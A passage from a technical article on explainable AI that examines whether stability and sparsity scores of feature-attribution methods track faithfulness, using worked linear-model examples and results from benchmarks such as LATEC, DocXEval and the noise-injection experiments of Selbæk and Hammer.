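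The right measure depends on what the user wants to know. If a loan applicant asks what would happen if they paid off all their debt, the effect of a tiny change in debt may be a poor guide, and a smoothed attribution could give a better answer. But if a researcher wants to know how the model responds exactly at the input, smoothing gives an average over nearby inputs instead.

### Choosing the balance directly

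Tadesse and colleagues argue that hyperparameters such as δ give users poor control over these properties. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), treats the attribution scores themselves as the quantities to optimise. The user assigns a weight to each property, and the method finds the scores that minimise the weighted sum of four losses:

- Faithfulness is the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient. An alternative version compares the model's output with the sum of each score times its feature's value.
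- Robustness, their name for stability, is the squared difference between attributions at different inputs.
- Smoothness is the squared difference between the scores of similar features within one attribution, such as neighbouring pixels.
- Complexity is the sum of the absolute scores.

If the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, this is a standard optimisation problem. For inputs that arrive later, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of functions, and treats the gradients of the model being explained as noisy observations of the ideal explanation.

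Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with four other methods on a set of simple functions, mostly with three features. They plotted the faithfulness loss against the robustness loss as the weights varied. For most functions, only POE covered the whole range of best possible trade-offs. SmoothGrad and LIME often gave attributions that could have been more faithful without being less stable.

We can work out the shape of the curve for their main pair of losses. In these experiments, the robustness loss gives equal weight to every pair of inputs, however far apart. The optimal attribution is then

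average gradient + s × (gradient at x − average gradient),

where s falls from 1 to 0 as the weight on robustness grows. The robustness loss is proportional to s², and the faithfulness loss to (1 − s)². Reducing s from 1 to 0.9 therefore cuts the robustness loss by 19% and costs only 1% of the largest faithfulness loss on the curve. The first gains in stability are cheap and later ones cost more, but none are free unless the gradient is the same everywhere. At s = 0, every input gets the same attribution.

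This is a much stronger requirement than stability under small changes, so the curves may overstate the conflict for someone who only wants nearly identical inputs to get similar explanations. The curves also depend on gradient matching as the measure of faithfulness. For the zigzag function, the constant explanation at the end of the curve is (0.5, 0.5), which has the worst gradient matching on the curve but correctly predicts the effect of raising b by 4. The alternative faithfulness loss is too lenient. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the scores in each of A, B, C and D sum to the linear model's output of 10, so all four get a perfect result.

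### What a penalty on complexity does

Combined with gradient matching, the complexity loss moves each score separately towards zero by a fixed amount, and any score that reaches zero stays there. If the loss weights lower each score by 1, the attribution for the earlier linear model, 4a + 3b + 2c + d, changes from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 1, 0). The attribution becomes sparser by both measures, as the entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.01 and the Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.42. The infidelity from deleting one feature at a time rises from 0 to 1 because every predicted effect is now too small by 1. The deletion test still gives 4.0, the best possible result, because the order hasn't changed.

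A moderate penalty can therefore make an attribution shorter while keeping the most important features at the top. This works only because the faithfulness loss ties the scores to the gradient, since the complexity loss alone would set every score to zero.

For the model that uses all four features equally, the same penalty lowers each score from 2.5 to 1.5. The complexity loss falls from 10 to 6, but the entropy and the Gini index don't change, because each feature still has an equal share of the total. A strong enough penalty would remove all four features at once. Tadesse and colleagues say that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear, but even a linear model's gradient has a higher complexity loss than an attribution of all zeros.

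In user studies, people audited models better with more faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with more stable ones. This is a reason to accept a less faithful explanation for some tasks, but it doesn't make stability evidence of faithfulness.

### Combining explainers

Averaging can also work across explainers. The method in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* takes several attributions for the same input and finds the weighted average that minimises a chosen score. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. For infidelity, the paper's first theorem says that

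infidelity of the mixture = weighted average infidelity − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each explainer's predicted effects and the mixture's. The mixture is therefore at least as faithful as the explainers are on average. It benefits from cancelling errors, as smoothing does.

A weighted average of explainers can still be less faithful than the best explainer in it. D, for example, gives A and B equal weight. Its infidelity is the average infidelity of A and B minus their disagreement, or 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, while A's is 0. Well-chosen weights avoid this, since we could put all the weight on A, but choosing them requires measuring infidelity.

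The researchers tried optimising stability alone, infidelity alone and the sum of the two. They chose the weights for each image using 50 samples of the score and evaluated the result on 200 new ones. This makes for a useful comparison, because the same seven explainers go into each mixture and only the objective changes. Here is the infidelity of each mixture on five image classifiers:

| Network | Equal weights | Optimised for stability | Optimised for both | Optimised for infidelity |
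|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

Optimising for stability gave slightly higher infidelity than equal weights on the first three networks and lower infidelity on the last two, which are transformers. On every network except SwinT, the stability-optimised mixture had higher infidelity than the best single explainer. Optimising for both stability and infidelity gave lower infidelity than equal weights on every network, and on the transformers it nearly matched optimising for infidelity alone.

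In a separate experiment on stability, minimising infidelity alone made the mixture less stable than an equally weighted one on four of five networks. So improving one objective does not reliably improve the other, but someone who measures both can often improve both.

Another experiment on ResNet18 is more favourable to stability. It used a different set of seven explainers and replaced deleted pixels with zeros when measuring infidelity. Here, optimising for stability lowered infidelity from 3.16 with equal weights to 2.97, while optimising for infidelity lowered it to 2.82. The mixture optimised for stability had the best score on ROAD, the deletion test of Rong and colleagues, where lower is better. Deleting the top tenth of pixels changed the model's confidence score by −3.36 for that mixture, −2.66 for the mixture optimised for infidelity and −2.21 for equal weights.

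The choice of candidates probably explains part of this. Guided Backprop was the most stable of the seven explainers and also had the best ROAD result at that level of deletion, so selecting for stability would tend to pick it. Selecting for stability then helps only if the most stable candidate happens to be faithful.

### Training a different model

Researchers can change the model instead of the explainer. In adversarial training, the model learns from inputs altered to cause as much error as possible, within a small limit on the change to each feature. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarially trained models have sparser attributions, as measured by the Gini index.

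In a linear model, an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For 4a + 3b + 2c + d and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Training against the attack therefore tends to shrink the sum of absolute weights, the quantity that Tadesse and colleagues penalise in the attribution.

Suppose adversarial training turns the model into 3a + 2b + c. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the correct attribution is now (3, 2, 1, 0), the same vector that the complexity penalty produced. This vector has an infidelity of 1 as an explanation of the old model and 0 as an explanation of the new one. Gradient times input gives the exact attribution for both models, so the attribution became sparser because the model changed, not because the explainer improved.

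Similarly, the SmoothGrad attribution is the exact gradient of a different model, which averages the original model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. If a lender makes decisions with the original model, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a model the lender doesn't use.

Adversarial training can improve the gradient's stability and faithfulness together because both depend on the model's curvature. Yeh and colleagues prove that the adversarial training loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the size of the gradient and on the curvature. Since this is only an upper bound, it doesn't guarantee that training will lower the curvature, but their results on MNIST are consistent with it:

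| Explainer | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Lowest-infidelity attribution | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so dividing all the outputs by 2.6 would lower the gradient's infidelity by about as much as adversarial training did, without changing the explanation's quality. Part of the fall in max-sensitivity could also come from smaller gradients. Two attributions of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a value of 2.32 means that the attributions had not all been scaled to that length.

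The last row gives the lowest infidelity that any attribution could reach, which is a better baseline for the gradient. That minimum also fell, from 0.46 to 0.06. The gradient's infidelity was about five times the minimum on the ordinary model and about six times on the adversarially trained one, so the gradient didn't become more faithful relative to the best available explanation. Its infidelity fell because the adversarially trained model was easier to explain or had smaller outputs.

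### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report sparsity, stability and faithfulness for the same set of models. They trained three versions of an image classifier on each of three datasets: FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). One version had ordinary training and another had adversarial training. The third combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They compared explanations on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. These are the results for the plain gradient:

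| Dataset and score | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST, relative output stability (lower is more stable) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| FMNIST, ROAD (higher is more faithful) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
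| CIFAR-10, ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The changes in sparsity don't match the changes in faithfulness. Adversarial training raised the Gini index most on FMNIST, where the ROAD score fell slightly. The largest gain in ROAD came from adding the blurring layer on ImageNette, where the Gini index barely changed. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised ROAD from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. In both cases, sparsity increased less than it did for plain gradients on FMNIST.

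Whether adversarial training makes explanations more stable depends on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the attribution maps changed less for adversarially trained models than for ordinarily trained ones. But the adversarially trained models had worse relative output stability on all three datasets. This score divides the change in the attribution by the change in the model's output, and higher is worse. If adversarial training halves the change in the attribution but cuts the change in the output to a quarter, the score doubles even though the attribution is steadier. Bhusal and colleagues treat the worse score as a failure that blurring should fix. Blurring does improve it, but for the plain gradient it remains slightly worse than under ordinary training.

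They also argue theoretically that low curvature makes gradients stable, using a single-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x). The gradient of this model is always a multiple of the weight vector w, so only its size and sign can change between inputs. The argument therefore can't explain why a map for a deeper network would move from some pixels to others.

The ROAD results have the same weakness as the infidelity results, because a deletion score depends on the model as well as the explainer. For the model 4a + 3b + 2c + d, deleting the features in the correct order gives an average output of 4.0. For the model 10a, it gives 2.0, because deleting a removes the whole output. Random deletion averages 5.0 for both models, so subtracting a random baseline doesn't remove the difference. Gradient times input is exactly right about both models, but it scores much better on the sparse one. A higher ROAD score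 after retraining could therefore mean that the attributions became more faithful, or only that the model now depends on fewer pixels.

The new models were also less accurate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on FMNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for FMNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students, who rated their trust in the classification on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary models, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurring. The students trusted the less accurate models more, probably because their maps looked cleaner.

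### When training targets the explanation itself

A developer can go further and train a model to produce attributions that look a certain way. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this on pictures of clothing placed over photographic backgrounds. They gave the models misleading shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the correct class. Some of their training objectives penalised attribution outside the clothing or pushed the attribution map to match its outline. These objectives concentrate the map on fewer pixels, although their goal is plausibility rather than sparsity.

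On average, these objectives increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy without the helpful shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Scores on a deletion-style faithfulness test improved only in some settings. By contrast, training on pictures that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the models rely more on the clothing, but often lowered the faithfulness score.

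In one case, training a model with a combination of objectives made it more accurate, less dependent on the coloured square and much more likely to produce maps that highlighted the clothing. The faithfulness score still fell across the explainers tested. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had increased the explanation's emphasis on the clothing more than it had increased the model's reliance on it.

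According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. This risk applies to both sparsity and stability. A developer who trains a model until its attributions score well on either one changes both the model and the attributions, and the score doesn't measure whether the attributions still match the model.

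## Do the proxies rank explainers as faithfulness tests do?

Choosing an explainer by its stability or sparsity assumes that the score ranks explainers roughly as a faithfulness test would. Researchers can check this by scoring the same explainers on every criterion and comparing the rankings. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on photographs in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. Klein and colleagues made it on images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space) in the LATEC benchmark, and *DocXEval* did so for models that process documents. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) covered stability and faithfulness, but not complexity, in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*.

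| Benchmark | Models and data | Explainers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stassin and colleagues | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs; ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | 9, plus 3 dummy maps | 14 |
| Xu-Darme and colleagues | ResNet-50 on 50 photographs | 7, plus 2 trivial maps | 10 |
| Klein and colleagues | 3 architectures and 3 datasets for each of the 3 types of data | 17 (14 on point clouds) | 20 |
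| *DocXEval* | 4 language and document models, 8 datasets | 13 | 17 |

All four summarise each explainer's scores over many inputs before comparing explainers. A benchmark with 2,000 images and 12 maps per image therefore has 12 data points for each metric, not 24,000.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation, on either of two ImageNet models, between metrics from different families, such as a stability score and a faithfulness test. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of explainers that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Metrics from the same family often agreed. The Gini index and entropy had a correlation of at least 0.94 on every model, and max-sensitivity and average sensitivity at least 0.88.

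This is weaker evidence against the proxies than it sounds. The researchers corrected for testing all 91 pairs of the 14 metrics, so with 12 maps, a pair of metrics needed a correlation of roughly 0.75 to count as significant. Two metrics that ranked 85% of the pairs of maps in the same order would have a correlation of 0.7, which would not count as significant.

The three dummy maps are more informative. They were random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a fixed Gaussian blob in the centre of the image. The blob came first on max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, as any constant map must. But it did consistently badly on complexity because it spreads its mass over a large area, so the two proxies gave opposite results for the same useless map.

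None of the faithfulness tests put all three dummies near the bottom on every model and dataset either, and the deletion test ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. That fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that blanking out random pixels can ruin this network's accuracy. The blob may deserve a decent score on some photographs, since the main object is usually near the centre.

Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white, random and uniform replacement values. For the deletion test, rankings from two replacement values sometimes had a correlation below 0.2, so they agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs of explainers. In those cases, a proxy that perfectly matched one ranking would agree with the other little more often than chance. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that deletion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement value.

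Stassin and colleagues warn that gradient-based explainers, whose maps are sparse and made of scattered pixels, will usually score higher than other explainers on these faithfulness tests. They advise comparing only explainers with similar maps. If deleting scattered pixels disrupts a network more than deleting solid patches does, sparse maps could get better faithfulness scores without being more faithful.

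Xu-Darme and colleagues left their trivial maps out of the correlations, which makes the comparison fairer to the proxies. Across the seven real explainers, the rank correlation between stability, measured by the local Lipschitz estimate, and the deletion test was 0.04. With only seven explainers, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The result also depends heavily on which explainers are included. Using the published averages, the correlation rises to 0.37 if we drop Grad-CAM and falls to −0.37 if we drop an explainer called FEM instead. Adding the two trivial maps to all seven explainers lowers it to −0.51, because they are the most stable maps and also the worst on deletion.

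Stability agreed much better with another faithfulness metric, with a correlation of 0.82. That metric is the average error when the attribution is used to predict the model's output at nearby images. The largest change allowed to an image was about the same as switching one pixel from white to black. Four of the seven explainers had an average error of 0.00, so the output probably hardly changed, and an attribution with tiny scores could predict it well. Tiny scores also tend to change little, which improves the Lipschitz estimate. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than the size of the scores, which the deletion test ignores.

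Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a different stability score that uses the model's outputs. It takes two nearby images, uses each one's attribution to predict the output at the midpoint, and measures the gap between the predictions. Constant maps no longer get the best score, because their gap equals the error they make when predicting the output at one image from the other. This score's correlation with the six faithfulness metrics averaged 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the Lipschitz estimate. It does better at least partly because it is close to a faithfulness test.

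### The largest benchmark

LATEC covers 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, model and dataset. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. For each type of data, Klein and colleagues ranked the explainers on each metric by taking each explainer's median score for every model and dataset, then averaging those medians.

The table below gives the average rank of eight explainers on each criterion, where lower is better. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and DeepLIFT SHAP averages over several references. LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) passes the output back through the network layer by layer. LRP Attention combines this with a transformer's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links each part of the input to the others. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting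 a linear model to sampled subsets of features.

| Explainer | Images: faithfulness | Images: stability | Images: complexity | Point clouds: faithfulness | Point clouds: stability | Point clouds: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
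| LRP Attention | 7.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 |

On images, stability has some support as a proxy. LIME and KernelSHAP do badly on both stability and faithfulness. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many references, has the best average rank for stability, 4.2, and Klein and colleagues count it among the most faithful explainers. On point clouds, though, LIME has the best average rank for faithfulness and the worst for stability. Rejecting unstable explainers, as the image results might suggest, would therefore rule out the one that ranks best for faithfulness.

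Sparsity fails in a different way. On images, LRP ranks first of 17 explainers on all three complexity metrics, but between 11th and 16th on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues call this a strong trade-off and attribute it to LRP giving weight to so few pixels that it leaves out important ones. Such a small set can also change quickly, which makes the explanation unstable. Expected Gradients is one of the most faithful explainers but ranks last on all three complexity metrics, so choosing by sparsity would rule it out first.

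They also tested Hooker and colleagues' finding that smoothing improves explainers. Neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad substantially improved faithfulness or stability, but SmoothGrad notably lowered complexity. So one explainer can look simpler than another without being more faithful.

Klein and colleagues doubt that complexity scores which treat each pixel separately measure how simple a map looks. This doubt about readability is not a reason to discount the complexity results on images, because a score could misjudge readability and still track faithfulness. The results for LRP and Expected Gradients are evidence against these scores tracking faithfulness, too.

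### When the two proxies disagree

Across all 17 explainers on images, the rank correlation between average stability and average complexity is −0.33, where a positive value would mean that explainers that do well on one tend to do well on the other. If two rankings each have a correlation of at least r with a third, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. Stability and complexity therefore can't both have a correlation above 0.58 with any single faithfulness ranking, which limits how well both can work as proxies.

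Even two stability scores can rank explainers in unrelated ways. On images, the rank correlation between max-sensitivity and relative output stability is 0.00. Integrated Gradients ranks first on max-sensitivity but 12th on relative output stability, while Expected Gradients ranks seventh and first, respectively. A likely reason is that relative output stability uses percentage changes in each feature's score, so a small change to a near-zero score can count as a large one. Sparse maps consist mostly of near-zero scores. Consistent with this, sparser explainers tend to do worse on relative output stability (rank correlation −0.59).

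The choice of faithfulness test matters just as much. Here are the rank correlations between each proxy's average ranking of the 14 explainers on point clouds and two of the faithfulness tests, where positive values mean that explainers which do well on the proxy also do well on the test:

| Proxy | Deletion test | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.65 | −0.44 |

Sparser explainers tend to rank higher on the deletion test, and more stable ones lower. Both relationships reverse on ROAD, a deletion test that Rong and colleagues designed to hide which features are missing. Three attention-based explainers account for much of this reversal. They are the three most stable and the three least sparse, and they take the bottom three places on the deletion test and the top three on ROAD.

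The average of the 11 faithfulness metrics has a correlation of −0.70 with stability and 0.50 with complexity. The first correlation would be statistically significant for 14 explainers, but the metrics being averaged disagree a lot. On point clouds, the explainers' average faithfulness ranks run only from 5.2 to 9.4, which is about the spread we would expect if each metric had ranked them at random, so there is no consensus for a proxy to match.

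Klein and colleagues measured this conflict on images by testing, for each explainer and criterion, whether the metrics' ranks agreed more closely than random ranks would. Averaged over the criteria, they did so in only about 27% of cases for gradient times input, DeepLIFT and two other explainers, but in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. They also found that rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures within one type of data, but differ substantially between types.

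### Document models

*DocXEval* (October 2026) gives the proxies their best result. It tests explainers on three tasks: classifying documents, labelling the words in them and answering questions about them. Its complexity scores count words and image patches instead of separate pixels. These are the four best explainers on each criterion, averaged over all tasks, datasets and models:

| Criterion | Top four explainers |
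|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, Raw Attention, Feature Ablation, Integrated Gradients |
| Stability | Attention Rollout, Raw Attention, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion |
| Complexity | LIME, Raw Attention, Occlusion, Feature Ablation |

Occlusion blanks out a sliding window of the input and records how the output changes, and Feature Ablation does the same for one word or patch at a time. Raw Attention uses the model's attention weights directly, and Attention Rollout combines them across layers.

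Three of the top four explainers on each proxy are also in the top four on faithfulness. Two random lists of four from the 13 explainers would share three or more only about 5% of the time. The simple gradient-based explainers also did badly on most metrics. Either proxy would have worked fairly well here for making a rough shortlist.

Neither stability nor sparsity would have identified the best explainer. Attention Rollout was the most stable, but its faithfulness results were mixed and it was among the worst on complexity. LIME was the sparsest, but it was not among the four most faithful. Many of the differences between explainers were not statistically significant.

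The faithfulness ranking favors explainers that work like the tests. Feature Ablation scores each word by replacing it and recording the change in output. One of the tests, faithfulness estimation, also replaces each word, then correlates the change in output with the word's score. The tests use the same replacement values as the explainers, so Feature Ablation should get a nearly perfect result on that test. Occlusion has a similar advantage. This doesn't make their explanations wrong, but it accounts for part of their lead.

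The tests agreed better than in the image studies, and five of them correlated strongly with each other. *DocXEval* chose replacement values that disturbed the models as little as possible, which may have helped. Two other tests were useless here. Monotonicity, which checks whether the output rises at every step as features are added back in order of importance, almost always gave zero. Infidelity, measured with random noise, gave most explainers nearly the same score.

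*DocXEval* reports correlations among faithfulness metrics and among complexity metrics, but not between the two groups. One of its complexity metrics, effective complexity, still allows a comparison, because the version used queries the model and is really a faithfulness test. It correlated very weakly with entropy and the Gini index, and not at all with a simple count of non-negligible scores. Those three metrics, which don't use the model, correlated with each other at about 0.54 to 0.66.

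In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found that entropy and the Gini index can rank a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one.

### Why a dozen explainers settle little

If the true correlation between a proxy and a faithfulness test is 0.5, a benchmark with 12 explainers has less than a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant correlation, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. An 80% chance would require about 29 explainers. Noise in the faithfulness test makes the correlation harder to detect.

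Testing more images doesn't solve the problem, because it makes each explainer's average more precise without adding explainers. LATEC also includes three variants of Grad-CAM and three attention methods, and related methods tend to succeed or fail together, so its 17 explainers count as fewer than 17 independent observations.

A null result from one of these benchmarks therefore can't rule out a moderate link between a proxy and faithfulness. The reversals are harder to dismiss, such as LIME's change of position between images and point clouds, or the opposite signs for deletion and ROAD. Any moderate link would depend on the data, the explainers and the test, so a developer would have to run a faithfulness test to check that it holds in their own case.

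### What an average hides

The explainer with the highest average faithfulness may not be the most faithful on most inputs. Suppose explainer P has a faithfulness of 0.62 on each of 100 images, while explainer Q has 0.65 on 80 of them and 0.40 on the other 20. P has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.60, but Q is more faithful on 80 of the images.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the ranking of explainers is across images. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and near 0 when the rankings look random. The average ranking is a good guide to a new image when alpha is high. But if alpha is low, even a proxy that reproduced the average ranking perfectly would often pick the wrong explainer for a particular input.

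Flagging bad explanations raises another difficulty, because someone who has already chosen an explainer needs to compare its explanations with each other. Here are three explainers' scores on two images, with higher values better throughout:

| Explainer | Image 1: stability, faithfulness | Image 2: stability, faithfulness | Average: stability, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
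| Y | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Z | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Average stability and average faithfulness have a correlation of 1, so stability ranks the explainers in the same order as faithfulness does. But each explainer's more stable explanation is its less faithful one. A lender who used Z and withheld its least stable explanations would withhold the more faithful ones.

Conversely, a proxy could fail to rank explainers but still identify the inputs on which a given explainer is unfaithful. To test this, researchers would need to correlate the proxy with a faithfulness test across inputs, separately for each explainer. This takes more care than running a larger benchmark, because both scores must come from the same inputs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for instance, measured faithfulness on 1,000 images but average sensitivity on only 100 of them. LATEC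 already provides much of the data for such a study, since Klein and colleagues released all 378,000 individual scores, an average of 50 for each combination they tested.

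## Do the proxies detect an explanation known to be worse?

When stability and a deletion test rank explainers differently, either could be wrong, and adding more explainers to the benchmark would not fix this. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by damaging an explanation by a known amount and checking whether each score gets worse.

Nobody needs to know the correct attribution to do this. Let φ be the explainer's attribution, φ* the correct one, and ζ random noise with a mean of zero that we add to φ. Then

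E‖φ + ζ − φ*‖² = ‖φ − φ*‖² + E‖ζ‖².

On average, noise increases the squared error by the same amount whether the original attribution was good or bad. For the linear model 4a + 3b + 2c + d at (1, 1, 1, 1), randomly adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from each attribution value raises explainer A's expected squared error from 0 to 4 and D's from 5 to 9. So a metric that tracks faithfulness should usually rank the original above the noisy copy.

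### Adding noise to explanations

Selbæk and Hammer ran this experiment on 13 real datasets in table form, covering subjects such as wine quality, spam and the strength of concrete. They trained models from four families (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) on 20 random splits of each dataset, and explained each model in four ways. Two of the explainers were SHAP and LIME. The other two produce a curve for each feature that shows how its value affects the output:

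- Partial dependence plots (PDP) set the feature to a given value in every row of data and average the model's outputs.
- Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in output as the feature moves through a series of narrow intervals, using only the rows that fall in each interval.

To treat all four alike, the researchers also turned the SHAP and LIME attributions into curves by averaging each feature's scores within about 20 ranges of its values. We can then get an attribution for any input by reading each feature's contribution off its curve.

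They added noise to each curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. As a further control, they shuffled each curve's values, so that a high income might get the contribution that belongs to a low one. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the contributions but removes their connection to the feature's values.

Selbæk and Hammer compared five existing scores with one of their own, which measures how well the curves reproduce the model's outputs. For each new input, they add up the contributions from the curves and calculate

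R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the model's outputs).

An R² of 1 means the curves reproduce the outputs exactly, and 0 means they do no better than always predicting the average. Shuffling lowered the average R² from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP and from 0.54 to −0.22 for LIME, so the shuffled explanations were much worse.

The table shows how often each score ranked the original explanation above the damaged one, as a percentage of cases. Guessing would give 50%.

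| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| R² | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Infidelity | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 | 73.8 |
| Gini index | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Entropy | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |

This is the strongest result for stability so far. Max-sensitivity detected the damage almost as well as faithfulness correlation did, and much better than infidelity. The two complexity scores did worse than guessing because they were usually better for the damaged explanation.

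### Why infidelity missed the shuffled curves

Infidelity is a faithfulness test, yet it rated the shuffled curves better in about two-thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mainly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves.

Their settings probably contributed, because they measured infidelity by making small random changes to the inputs. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best attribution for changes this small is close to the gradient. The curves instead give contributions relative to the average. Suppose a model computes 4a, and a has an average of 0.5. When a is 0.5, its correct contribution is 0, but infidelity is calculated as if that 0 meant that small changes in a have no effect. The original explanation therefore gets a poor score despite being correct.

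Noise makes the scores larger and increases the error further, so infidelity can detect it. Shuffling leaves the sizes about the same, so infidelity has little to detect. Drawing straight lines between shuffled points also pulls some values towards the average, which may be why the shuffled version often scored better.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a metric that rates a shuffled explanation as better isn't measuring faithfulness. This is fair for infidelity with these settings, but a version of infidelity that deletes features might do better. For faithfulness correlation, they replaced each feature with its average, which suits scores measured relative to the average.

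### Why damage made explanations look sparser

Selbæk and Hammer explain the complexity results by noting that noise tends to inflate some features more than others, which concentrates the attribution on fewer features and improves both scores.

That can't fully explain the shuffled case, because shuffling adds no new values. Correlations between features might help explain it. If two features rise and fall together and have similar curves, their contributions will usually be similar in size. Shuffling the two curves separately makes the contributions less equal, which again makes the explanation look sparser.

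The results also depend on how the researchers scaled the noise. They made it proportional to the variation in each curve, so a feature the model ignores has a flat curve and gets no noise. Their experiment therefore left out the kind of error that complexity scores detect best, in which an explainer assigns importance to irrelevant features. If they had added equal noise to every feature, entropy and the Gini index might have done better on models that use only a few features.

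Preferring the less sparse explanation isn't a reliable alternative, although it would have been right in about two-thirds of these cases. Whether an error makes an attribution look sparser depends on the type of error, and a user who doesn't know the correct attribution won't know the type either.

### The same scores on undamaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the four explainers without damaging them. For each model and data split, they ranked the explainers by R² and by each of the other scores, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then averaged over all 1,040 combinations. They also calculated each correlation with all the datasets, models and explainers pooled together:

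| Score | Average correlation within a model | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.452 | 0.628 |
| Infidelity | 0.433 | 0.120 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.035 | −0.237 |
| Gini index | 0.012 | 0.190 |
| Entropy | 0.003 | −0.090 |

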